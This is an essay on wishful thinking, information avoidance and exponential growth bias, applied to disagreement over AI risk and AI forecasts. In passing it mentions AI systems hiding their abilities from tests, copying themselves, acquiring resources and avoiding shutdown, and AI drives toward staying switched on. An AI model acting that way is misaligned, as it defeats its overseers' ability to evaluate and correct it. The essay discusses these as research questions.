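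Investors might have had practical reasons to look less in a falling market, but two details suggest that feelings mattered. Those who held only bonds, and so had less to fear from falling share prices, logged in more when the stock market was down. Investors were also more likely to log in several times over a weekend when the market had risen, although it was closed and they could learn nothing new from a second visit. Still, logins fell by 9.5%, so most of the usual checking continued. Not looking may also help some investors, since Sicherman and colleagues found that people who check less after the market falls also tend to trade less in falling markets, which could protect them from selling in a panic.

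The stakes are higher in Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder with no cure. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Only about 10 to 15% of people who know they are at risk have taken the genetic test, according to Huntington's Disease News' *Genetic Testing for Huntington's Declined Due to Lack of Effective Treatments*. Karen Anderson, who led the underlying study, said people have important and relevant reasons to decline. A positive result would take away hope without offering any treatment.

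Yet the result would be useful for decisions about children, savings or retirement. Golman and colleagues describe research by Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, which found that untested people at risk made the same life decisions as people who had tested negative, and very different ones from people who had tested positive. Someone who takes a substantial risk seriously should usually make choices somewhere between those of the two tested groups. Declining the test can be a considered choice, but living as though it had come back negative is harder to defend.

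Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, point out that even such data can't show whether people are optimistic because they want to avoid fear or for some other reason.

### Other ways of not knowing

People sometimes avoid unwelcome information by not collecting it. In a study by Ganguly and Tasoff, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one herpes virus, and 16% did so to avoid learning about a second virus that most considered more serious. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never returned for the result. Of these, 23% said they were afraid of the result, which is only about 4% of everyone tested. The rest gave other reasons.

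People can also receive information and pay little attention to it. In a 1967 experiment, Brock and Balloun played recorded speeches through static that listeners could clear by pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more often during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one affirming it, and non-smokers did the opposite.

A third method is to interpret the evidence favourably. Babcock and colleagues gave negotiators the papers from a legal case and paid them for correctly predicting the judge's decision. Some learned which side they would represent before reading the papers, and others afterwards. Those who learned their side first made far more biased predictions and more often failed to settle. Both groups had the same papers and incentives, so the bias came from reading with a side already in mind. An engineer who reads the case for AI risk after joining an AI company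 is in a similar position to those who learned their side first, and so is a student who reads it after joining a campaign to stop AI.

People can also forget unwelcome information. Shu and Gino found that participants who had cheated on a task remembered fewer items from a moral code they had read, even when the researchers paid them to remember. Finally, people can make a test of their ability uninformative. In a study by Berglas and Jones, participants praised for their answers to impossible questions often chose, before the next round, to take a drug they thought would impair them, so that they could blame the drug if they did badly.

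### Five experiments on wishful thinking

Wishful thinking is hard to prove outside a laboratory, because people who differ in what they hope for usually also differ in what they know. In five experiments with 1,714 participants, Engelmann and colleagues solved this problem by changing what people hoped for while keeping the evidence the same.

The first took place in Amsterdam. Each participant wore an electrode on the wrist, set to give a shock that they rated between 7 and 9 on a ten-point pain scale. A striped pattern appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to report whether it tilted left or right. A left tilt meant danger in some rounds and a right tilt in others. After a dangerous pattern, there was a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds. The answer did not affect the shock, and a correct answer could win money, so the best strategy was to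 be accurate.

Participants were right less often when the pattern meant a possible shock. Later experiments, run online, replaced shocks with money that participants could lose. Across the first four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for harmless patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would score 50%, so the threat reduced accuracy above chance by almost a third.

| Experiment | Participants | Threat | Task | Accuracy gap | Did a larger bonus shrink the gap? |
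|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one pattern | About 4 points | No clear effect |
| 2 | 221 | Losing money | Tilt of one pattern | About 17 points | No clear effect |
| 3 | 426 | Losing money | Overall tilt of eight patterns in a row | About 4 points | No clear effect |
| 4 | 407 | Losing money | Whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | About 8 points | Only for some people who counted dots |
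| 5 | 600 | Losing money, or failing to gain it | Tilt of one pattern | About 14 points for losses, about 5 the other way for gains | Not tested |

Other explanations fit the data less well. Some participants might have thought their answers controlled the losses, but the gap was about as large among the 81% who correctly said afterwards that their answers did not. If fear had simply made people sloppy, accuracy should have been clearly higher when there was nothing to lose, but it was between the scores for harmless and threatening patterns.

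The researchers had predicted the results with a model of self-deception as a trade-off. In simplified symbols, let d be how far a person shifts a belief away from their honest view. Each unit of shift relieves an amount of dread A. Being wrong costs Md²/2 in lost bonus, where M is the size of the bonus, and fooling oneself takes mental effort kd², where k is higher when the evidence is clearer. The person gains most where the relief from a little more self-deception equals its cost:

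A = Md + 2kd, which gives d = A/(M + 2k).

With A = 2, M = 10 and k = 5, the shift is 10 percentage points, so someone whose honest estimate of the chance of danger is 60% will believe it is 50%. Making the evidence much clearer (k = 45) reduces the shift to 2 percentage points. Multiplying the bonus by 200 reduces it to 0.1 percentage points.

The prediction about clarity held in all four experiments that tested it. With electric shocks, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. The prediction about money mostly failed. In the first three experiments, a larger bonus did not reliably reduce wishful thinking, although people responded more slowly and said they concentrated harder when more money was at stake. The large bonus was 20 times the small one in the first experiment, 80 times in the second and 200 times in the third and fourth. Raising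 the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made participants more anxious but not significantly more biased.

In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. The 9% who always counted showed little wishful thinking and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. A larger bonus reduced the bias among the 38% who sometimes counted, but made no significant difference among those who never did. So incentives worked when they led people to obtain clearer evidence. Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people do not weigh the costs of self-deception at the margin. Self-deception seems closer to an automatic process that goes as far as the evidence allows.

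Participants were judging stripes and dots, and the researchers warn that the size of the effect depends heavily on context. Participants also couldn't prevent the shock or the loss, and nobody knows whether being able to would weaken wishful thinking or strengthen it. The results still give a reason to expect wishful thinking about AI risk, where the evidence is very ambiguous. They also suggest that urging people to care more about the truth will reduce it less than giving them evidence they can count.

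### Bengio's change of mind

People have more time to reason in a debate about AI than when they see a flashing pattern, but their wishes can influence their reasoning too. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would convince an impartial observer, and they reach that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. Their wishes affect which memories they search and which studies they examine for flaws. Because each step seems reasonable, they feel objective.

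In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine caused a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little, but how much coffee the men drank made no such difference.

Yoshua Bengio's account of how he came to fear AI closely resembles Kunda's description. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of advanced AI. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but went on feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way". His reasons were that human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, that its benefits would arrive long before its dangers, and that it was hard to design safety measures for systems that did not exist yet. These arguments were not foolish, and many of his colleagues accepted them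 too.

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning. He dropped his estimate that human-level AI was "decades to centuries" away and put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He found this painful to accept because it meant asking whether his life's work had contributed to something very destructive. Thinking about his young grandchild made the possibility hard to dismiss.

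Bengio's story could also be read as ordinary learning. AI systems were weak in 2019, so a long timeline was reasonable, and he revised it when they improved. A careful scientist would also look for failures after seeing a surprising result. The stronger sign of motivated reasoning is that in 2019 he accepted that the danger might be real, yet doesn't seem to have asked what that implied for his own research, which Cohen would call implicatory denial. But Bengio wrote this account from memory after changing his mind, and people who convert to a new view may exaggerate how blind they were before.

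### Pay, career and identity

Bengio sees the same process at AI companies. Interviewed for *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he said that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition then pushes them to see themselves as doing inherently beneficial work. He said that people don't "even allow certain thoughts to arise" when these threaten their self-image.

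In that interview Bengio also said he had become more optimistic "by a big margin" because of research at LawZero, a nonprofit set up to develop his ideas, on AI that would make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. He admitted that few people who worry about catastrophic AI share his confidence. He has much the same reason to hope LawZero's method works as an OpenAI researcher has to hope OpenAI's does. That is a reason to check the research carefully rather than reject it.

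People who warn about AI also have motives. Goldman notes that LawZero's backers include funders concerned with existential risk, and an organisation with such donors could lose income if the danger turned out to be small. Someone who had changed career, friends and plans because of AI risk would then have to accept having done so for nothing. Golman and colleagues call such commitments belief investments. People who have made them tend to avoid information that threatens the belief, much as they might keep paying for a failing project.

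Some people also expect the worst to protect themselves from disappointment, a tendency called defensive pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire. People who scored higher showed somewhat less wishful thinking, but the link was statistically clear only after the researchers excluded participants who had found the instructions difficult.

Even news about a terrible outcome can be welcome if it confirms what a person already thinks. Sunstein and colleagues gave people a forecast of warming in the United States by 2100, then a new one that was either better or worse. Strong believers in climate change revised their estimates more after bad news than after good news. People with little belief in it lowered their estimates after good news but did not change them after bad news.

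In the experiments, a loss 50 times larger produced no significant increase in wishful thinking. Equity in an AI company may still distort judgement more than a salary at a nonprofit, but these results offer little support for the idea that the people with the most money at stake are the most biased. Identity may matter as much as pay. People with no personal stake can also be affected, because denial can spread through an organisation when its members depend on one another's optimism.

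### What AI experts disagree about

The arguments about AI risk would matter less if motives explained most of the disagreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for explanations in a survey of 111 AI experts, mostly academics who had published in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

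The clusters overlap more than people following the debate might expect. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they think the danger is real but smaller than the strongest warnings imply.

Field also asked how well the experts knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of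 the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. The evidence is weak. In Field's survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Only about 10% of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the survey.

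The survey included a small experiment that tested cause more directly. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of four texts: an essay by Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. None of the texts changed opinions much. If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, a clear statement of them should have changed opinions more, but each participant read only one short passage, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

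*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract the arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that guests differed on existential risk mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. They disagree about how fast capabilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The study covers only what the guests said, so it can't rule out motives that shaped their forecasts, but it does identify questions that evidence could help answer.

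### When apparent bias is ordinary learning

Two people who weigh the same evidence honestly can reach different conclusions if they started with different beliefs. Suppose a test reports that an AI model is hiding its abilities. The test has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case its result is correct. Otherwise it is flawed and reports hidden abilities half the time, whether or not the model has them.

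A sceptic who began with a 1% belief that the model was hiding anything should expect a positive report with probability 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.108. Only 0.008 of that comes from sound tests. After seeing the report, she should therefore put the chance that the test was flawed at 93%. A colleague who started at 50% should put that chance at only 20%, so she will look to the colleague as if she is making excuses.

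But she should still change her mind a little. Her belief that the model is hiding abilities should rise from 1% to about 8%, while her colleague's rises from 50% to 90%. So a person can criticise an unwelcome study and still be reasoning honestly. It is more suspicious if they agree that the evidence has some value but never change their belief.

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about optimism. In a well-known type of experiment, people estimate their own risk of some misfortune, learn the average risk and then estimate again. They seem to change their answers more after good news than after bad. Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that unbiased people who follow ordinary probability theory can show the same pattern.

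For example, two people might each have good reason to think their own odds of a disease are half the average odds. One believes the average risk is 20%, so she puts her own at 11.1%. The other believes it is 40%, so he puts his at 25%. Both then learn that the average is 30% and correctly revise their own risk to 17.6%. Each had been wrong about the average by ten points, but he lowered his estimate by 7.4 points after good news, while she raised hers by only 6.5 points after bad news.

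Burton and colleagues (2022) found the same apparent optimism with neutral events, which suggests that the method itself can produce the pattern.

In 2020, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand made a related objection to studies of political reasoning. Researchers often show people evidence that supports or contradicts their party's views and attribute the difference in their reactions to motive. But supporters of different parties also have different prior beliefs about the facts, so such a study can't separate the effect of what people want to believe from the effect of what they already believed. The same problem affects the finding that people with the most scientific knowledge are the most divided about climate change. They may be using their knowledge to defend their side, or they may have learned different things from sources they trust.

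Engelmann and colleagues largely avoid the objection by varying which pattern was dangerous, so prior beliefs about the patterns could not explain the gap. Wishful thinking therefore does exist, at least in simple tasks where people have something to lose. This doesn't show that any particular person in the AI debate is thinking wishfully.

Even if the accusation is correct, it doesn't settle the argument. An engineer who wants AI to be safe may be right that it is, and an activist who enjoys predicting disaster may be right to predict it. Listeners who can check the reasons for a view should do that rather than weigh the speaker's motives. Motives matter when listeners can't check the reasons and have to rely on the speaker's judgement. They should then give less weight to a view that suits the speaker, whichever view it is, and somewhat more to one that disadvantages the speaker.

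### Techniques for checking one's own reasoning

Bengio asks people on both sides, including his own, to examine the emotions behind their certainty. This is sensible, but intending to be fair may not be enough. In a 1984 study, Lord, Lepper and Preston asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to evaluate research on whether it deters crime. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce their bias. The researchers told another group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This technique, called considering the opposite, greatly reduced the bias.

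Someone reading that an AI model passed its safety tests could ask whether they would have trusted the same tests if the model had failed. A person who warns about AI could ask whether a frightening demonstration would have seemed well designed if the model had behaved well. Keeping the exercise short helps. When Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker asked people to think of ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently, those people became more convinced that the real outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found the task so hard.

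Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset* (2021) offers several thought tests of this kind. In the selective sceptic test, you ask whether a piece of evidence would seem as credible if it supported the other side. In the conformity test, you ask whether you would keep a view if everyone around you dropped it. This is useful both in a company where everyone is calm about AI risk and in a community where everyone is frightened. In the outsider test, you ask what a newcomer would do in your place. Galef's example is Intel's decision to leave its failing memory-chip business in the 1980s, after Andy Grove asked what a new chief executive would do and the answer was to get out.

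The selective sceptic test is nearly the same as considering the opposite, so it has experimental support. The other techniques rest mostly on examples like Grove's, and a story about a decision that went well can't show how often a technique works.

Another approach is to make the unwelcome conclusion less frightening before judging whether it is true. In a 2008 essay, *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, advised people to imagine in detail what they would do if the belief they feared were correct. A researcher at an AI company might work out how long her savings would last and where else she could work before considering whether the company is dangerous. A full-time campaigner on AI risk could plan what other career to pursue if the risk turned out to be tiny.

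Studies of medical testing support the idea indirectly. In one that Golman and colleagues describe, 33% to 47% of people wanted a genetic test when no treatment existed, and 80% to 93% wanted it when one did. Treatment also makes a test more useful, so reduced fear may explain only part of the increase. Another study found that people who expected bad news to devastate them were less keen to learn their risk of a disease, unless they believed they could lower it.

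People may also overestimate how unhappy knowing bad news would make them. Researchers followed patients after bowel operations, some permanent and others possibly reversible. The patients with no hope of reversal adapted, and within six months they were about as happy as the general population. Those whose operations might be reversed became steadily less happy. Nobody has shown that people who come to believe in a high risk of extinction would adapt in the same way, since that risk, unlike a permanent medical condition, leaves the outcome open.

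Stating in advance what would change one's mind is a stricter test. Before the result of a safety evaluation arrives, a person can write down what their estimate of the risk would be after each possible outcome. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an alarming result has to be willing to lower it after a reassuring one. Writing the numbers down makes it harder to decide later that the evaluation was never informative. However, a person can still choose evaluations that are unlikely to produce unwelcome results, and the method is useful only if a relevant result will arrive reasonably soon.

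People can also ask an opponent for help. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of five managers could request further arguments about a business decision. All the groups preferred arguments that supported the majority's view, most strongly when everyone agreed and least strongly when two members dissented. In an adversarial collaboration, a method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed, people who disagree design a study together and decide beforehand what would count as evidence for each side.

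For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mainly people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Koçak and colleagues also observe that months of structured discussion among experts produced little convergence.

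The participants searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One leading candidate was whether evaluators would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the groups expected one of their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap between them. The study can't show whether they were relying on considerations that a few years of evidence would barely affect, or were less open to changing their minds than they thought.

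The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or in human well-being. The sceptics gave that a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. So much of their disagreement about this century seems to be about how quickly AI will become powerful enough to do such harm.

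## Underestimating fast progress

Much of that disagreement is about how quickly AI will become dangerous. Speed is hard to judge when a quantity keeps doubling, because people tend to project its growth as a straight line, a mistake known as exponential growth bias.

Suppose AI models can complete software tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. Someone who saw it rise from one hour to two might expect another hour every four months:

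| Months from the start | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (hours) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Doubling (hours) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

After eight months the two projections are only an hour apart, so the mistake is easy to miss. After two years the straight line is too low by a factor of nine. Starting again from newer data doesn't fix this. Someone who sees at the end of the first year that the length has just risen from 4 hours to 8, and adds 4 hours for each later period, expects 20 hours at the end of the second year, which is still less than a third of the right answer.

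### Experiments on repeated doubling

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes the results with a simple model. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as though the factor were about e^(βb), with β usually below 0.2. For a series that doubles at each step, β = 0.2 gives a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. People would then expect 2.3-fold growth over six steps, when the actual growth is 64-fold. They can therefore underestimate growth even more than they would by extending a straight line.

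Some people do better. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that about a quarter of those who saw numbers answered correctly. In *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) paid a representative US sample for accurate answers and classed about a third as fully biased. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were.

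The bias may affect people's finances, because it makes loans look cheaper and savings less rewarding than they are. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences between households. But *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy* found that biased people in Sweden also tended to know less about finance in general, which could explain part of the link.

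For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online studies with Americans in late March 2020, when US Covid-19 cases were doubling about every three days. In the first study, people guessed the number of cases on each of the past five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth, by 45.7% on average.

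In the second study, half the participants first read a three-sentence warning about the bias. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Half had to guess in five three-day steps, and their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who guessed in one go. Both treatments also increased support for social distancing. These effects were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin, and the studies measured opinions immediately afterwards rather than later behaviour.

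### Forecasts of AI since 2024

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

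The survey's previous round, in 2023, had produced a similar estimate of 27 years, as VentureBeat reported in *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that such medians depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. These choices are unlikely to explain an error of nearly 30 years. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median of 2054 implies only about a 4% chance of one by September 2026.

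The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records. In its first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20%, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

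Forecasts of benchmark scores (results on standard tests for AI models) have a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025. The group was far from typical, since most of them expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2040. For 2026, Todd scored his own LEAP forecasts, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's medians from a survey in April and May. One of its questions used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models: the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

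| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
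| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| METR's task length, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but the 421 forecasters had made a more accurate prediction several months earlier. They expected scores to reach 40% a year before the date for which Todd predicted 32%.

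Todd concludes that the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But experts may not have been more accurate than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022, though these covered other risks as well as AI.

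### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

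On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

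The main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

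They then projected the new figures forward in several ways. Extending either the recent rate of progress or the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave a date in the second half of 2027. Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. These methods agree partly because they share evidence about one company, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement between independent estimates would.

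The METR estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If 80% of that smaller acceleration is due to AI, AI's effect is about 1.3 times instead of 1.7. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. A large revision was reasonable after such a surprise, but readers who trust the estimate less should make a smaller one.

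### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known predictions about AI were much too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five that had come due by September, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true. The failed predictions included radiologists becoming obsolete by 2021 and AI becoming smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing claims, which are probably the most likely to fail, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

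Effects on the wider economy have also been slower than the benchmark scores might suggest. Todd finds no large effect on GDP or employment so far, though he and most other forecasters had expected none by now. Revenue, however, grew slightly faster than even *AI 2027* predicted, and Epoch AI's forecasters underestimated it by almost half. The same forecasters overestimated public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

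Todd has a stake in the result, since a finding that almost everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress vindicates him. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AI matching human abilities by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them concern benchmarks, where AI has improved especially fast. But he reports his own forecasting errors and says that his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

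Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly but expects full automation much later, with a median estimate of 2040. His disagreement with Kokotajlo, recorded by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, is mainly about whether AI can greatly accelerate its own development without more computing power. This would happen if AI found more efficient methods that produced better AI, and the loop repeated many times before running out. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to consider this likely and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Benchmark records can't settle the disagreement, because a trend can continue for years without showing whether such a loop will start.

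### Bias or reasonable doubt

Exponential growth bias explains some of the errors in these forecasts. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Some people who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend at all.

In other cases, forecasters expected growth to speed up but chose too slow a rate. Many of the people who underestimated revenue assumed that it would double or triple in a year, which is exponential growth, but it grew about 4.8 times. The LEAP experts expected METR's task length to grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland had already estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

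That choice was easier to defend in early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) recall much discussion at the end of 2024 about whether making models larger had stopped improving them. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends.

A forecaster can greatly underestimate fast progress without being biased. Suppose someone thinks a quantity is equally likely to double every four months or every eight. After two years, it will have grown 64 times in the first case and 8 times in the second. A forecast midway between them, measured in doublings, is about 23 times. If the faster trend continues, that forecast is too low by a factor of almost three, even though the person's uncertainty was reasonable at the time.

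The forecasting errors are also correlated. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts of its performance in mathematics and programming, and of AI revenue, can all be too low for the same reason, so ten such errors may reflect little more than one mistaken judgement about the rate of progress.

The forecasts about Millennium problems seem to involve another kind of doubt. Todd thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having original insights, and he could not have estimated the size of that gap from any series of doublings.

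Doubt about the rate of progress seems to explain more of the error than straight-line thinking does, and wishful thinking may have contributed too. But by April 2026 the faster trend had lasted more than two years, so the LEAP experts had less reason than Todd to expect a return to the slower one.

### Charts, scores and schedules

People underestimate fast growth much less when it is described by its doubling time. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many of a country's residents would catch a disease in 30 days, starting from 974 cases. The median answer was 15,000 when they read that cases grew by 26% a day, and 256,000 when they read that cases doubled every three days. The correct answer was about a million in both versions, so most people still guessed too low with the doubling time. Working through the doublings one at a time, as Lammers and colleagues asked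 people to do, should help further.

On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people predicted the course of epidemics from graphs. They underestimated growth badly on ordinary charts but came close on logarithmic ones at some growth rates. Evidence is mixed on whether such charts change opinions. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* found that they did, while *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on support for confinement. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can make a trend look more certain than it is. Extending such a line would have missed the acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic.

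People can't learn from such mistakes unless they state their forecasts precisely enough to be proved wrong. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the answer to LEAP's question about a Millennium problem by 2030 turns out to be yes, the 20% forecast will score (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. A 60% forecast would score 0.16, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25.

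The method rewards honesty. If a person really believes the chance is q but states p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating a danger or playing it down therefore makes the expected score worse.

Scoring works only if the question is about what people care about. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) points out that LEAP's panellists predicted what share of the panel would later choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. News of LEAP's first results gave their forecast, 23%, as the chance of "rapid" progress.

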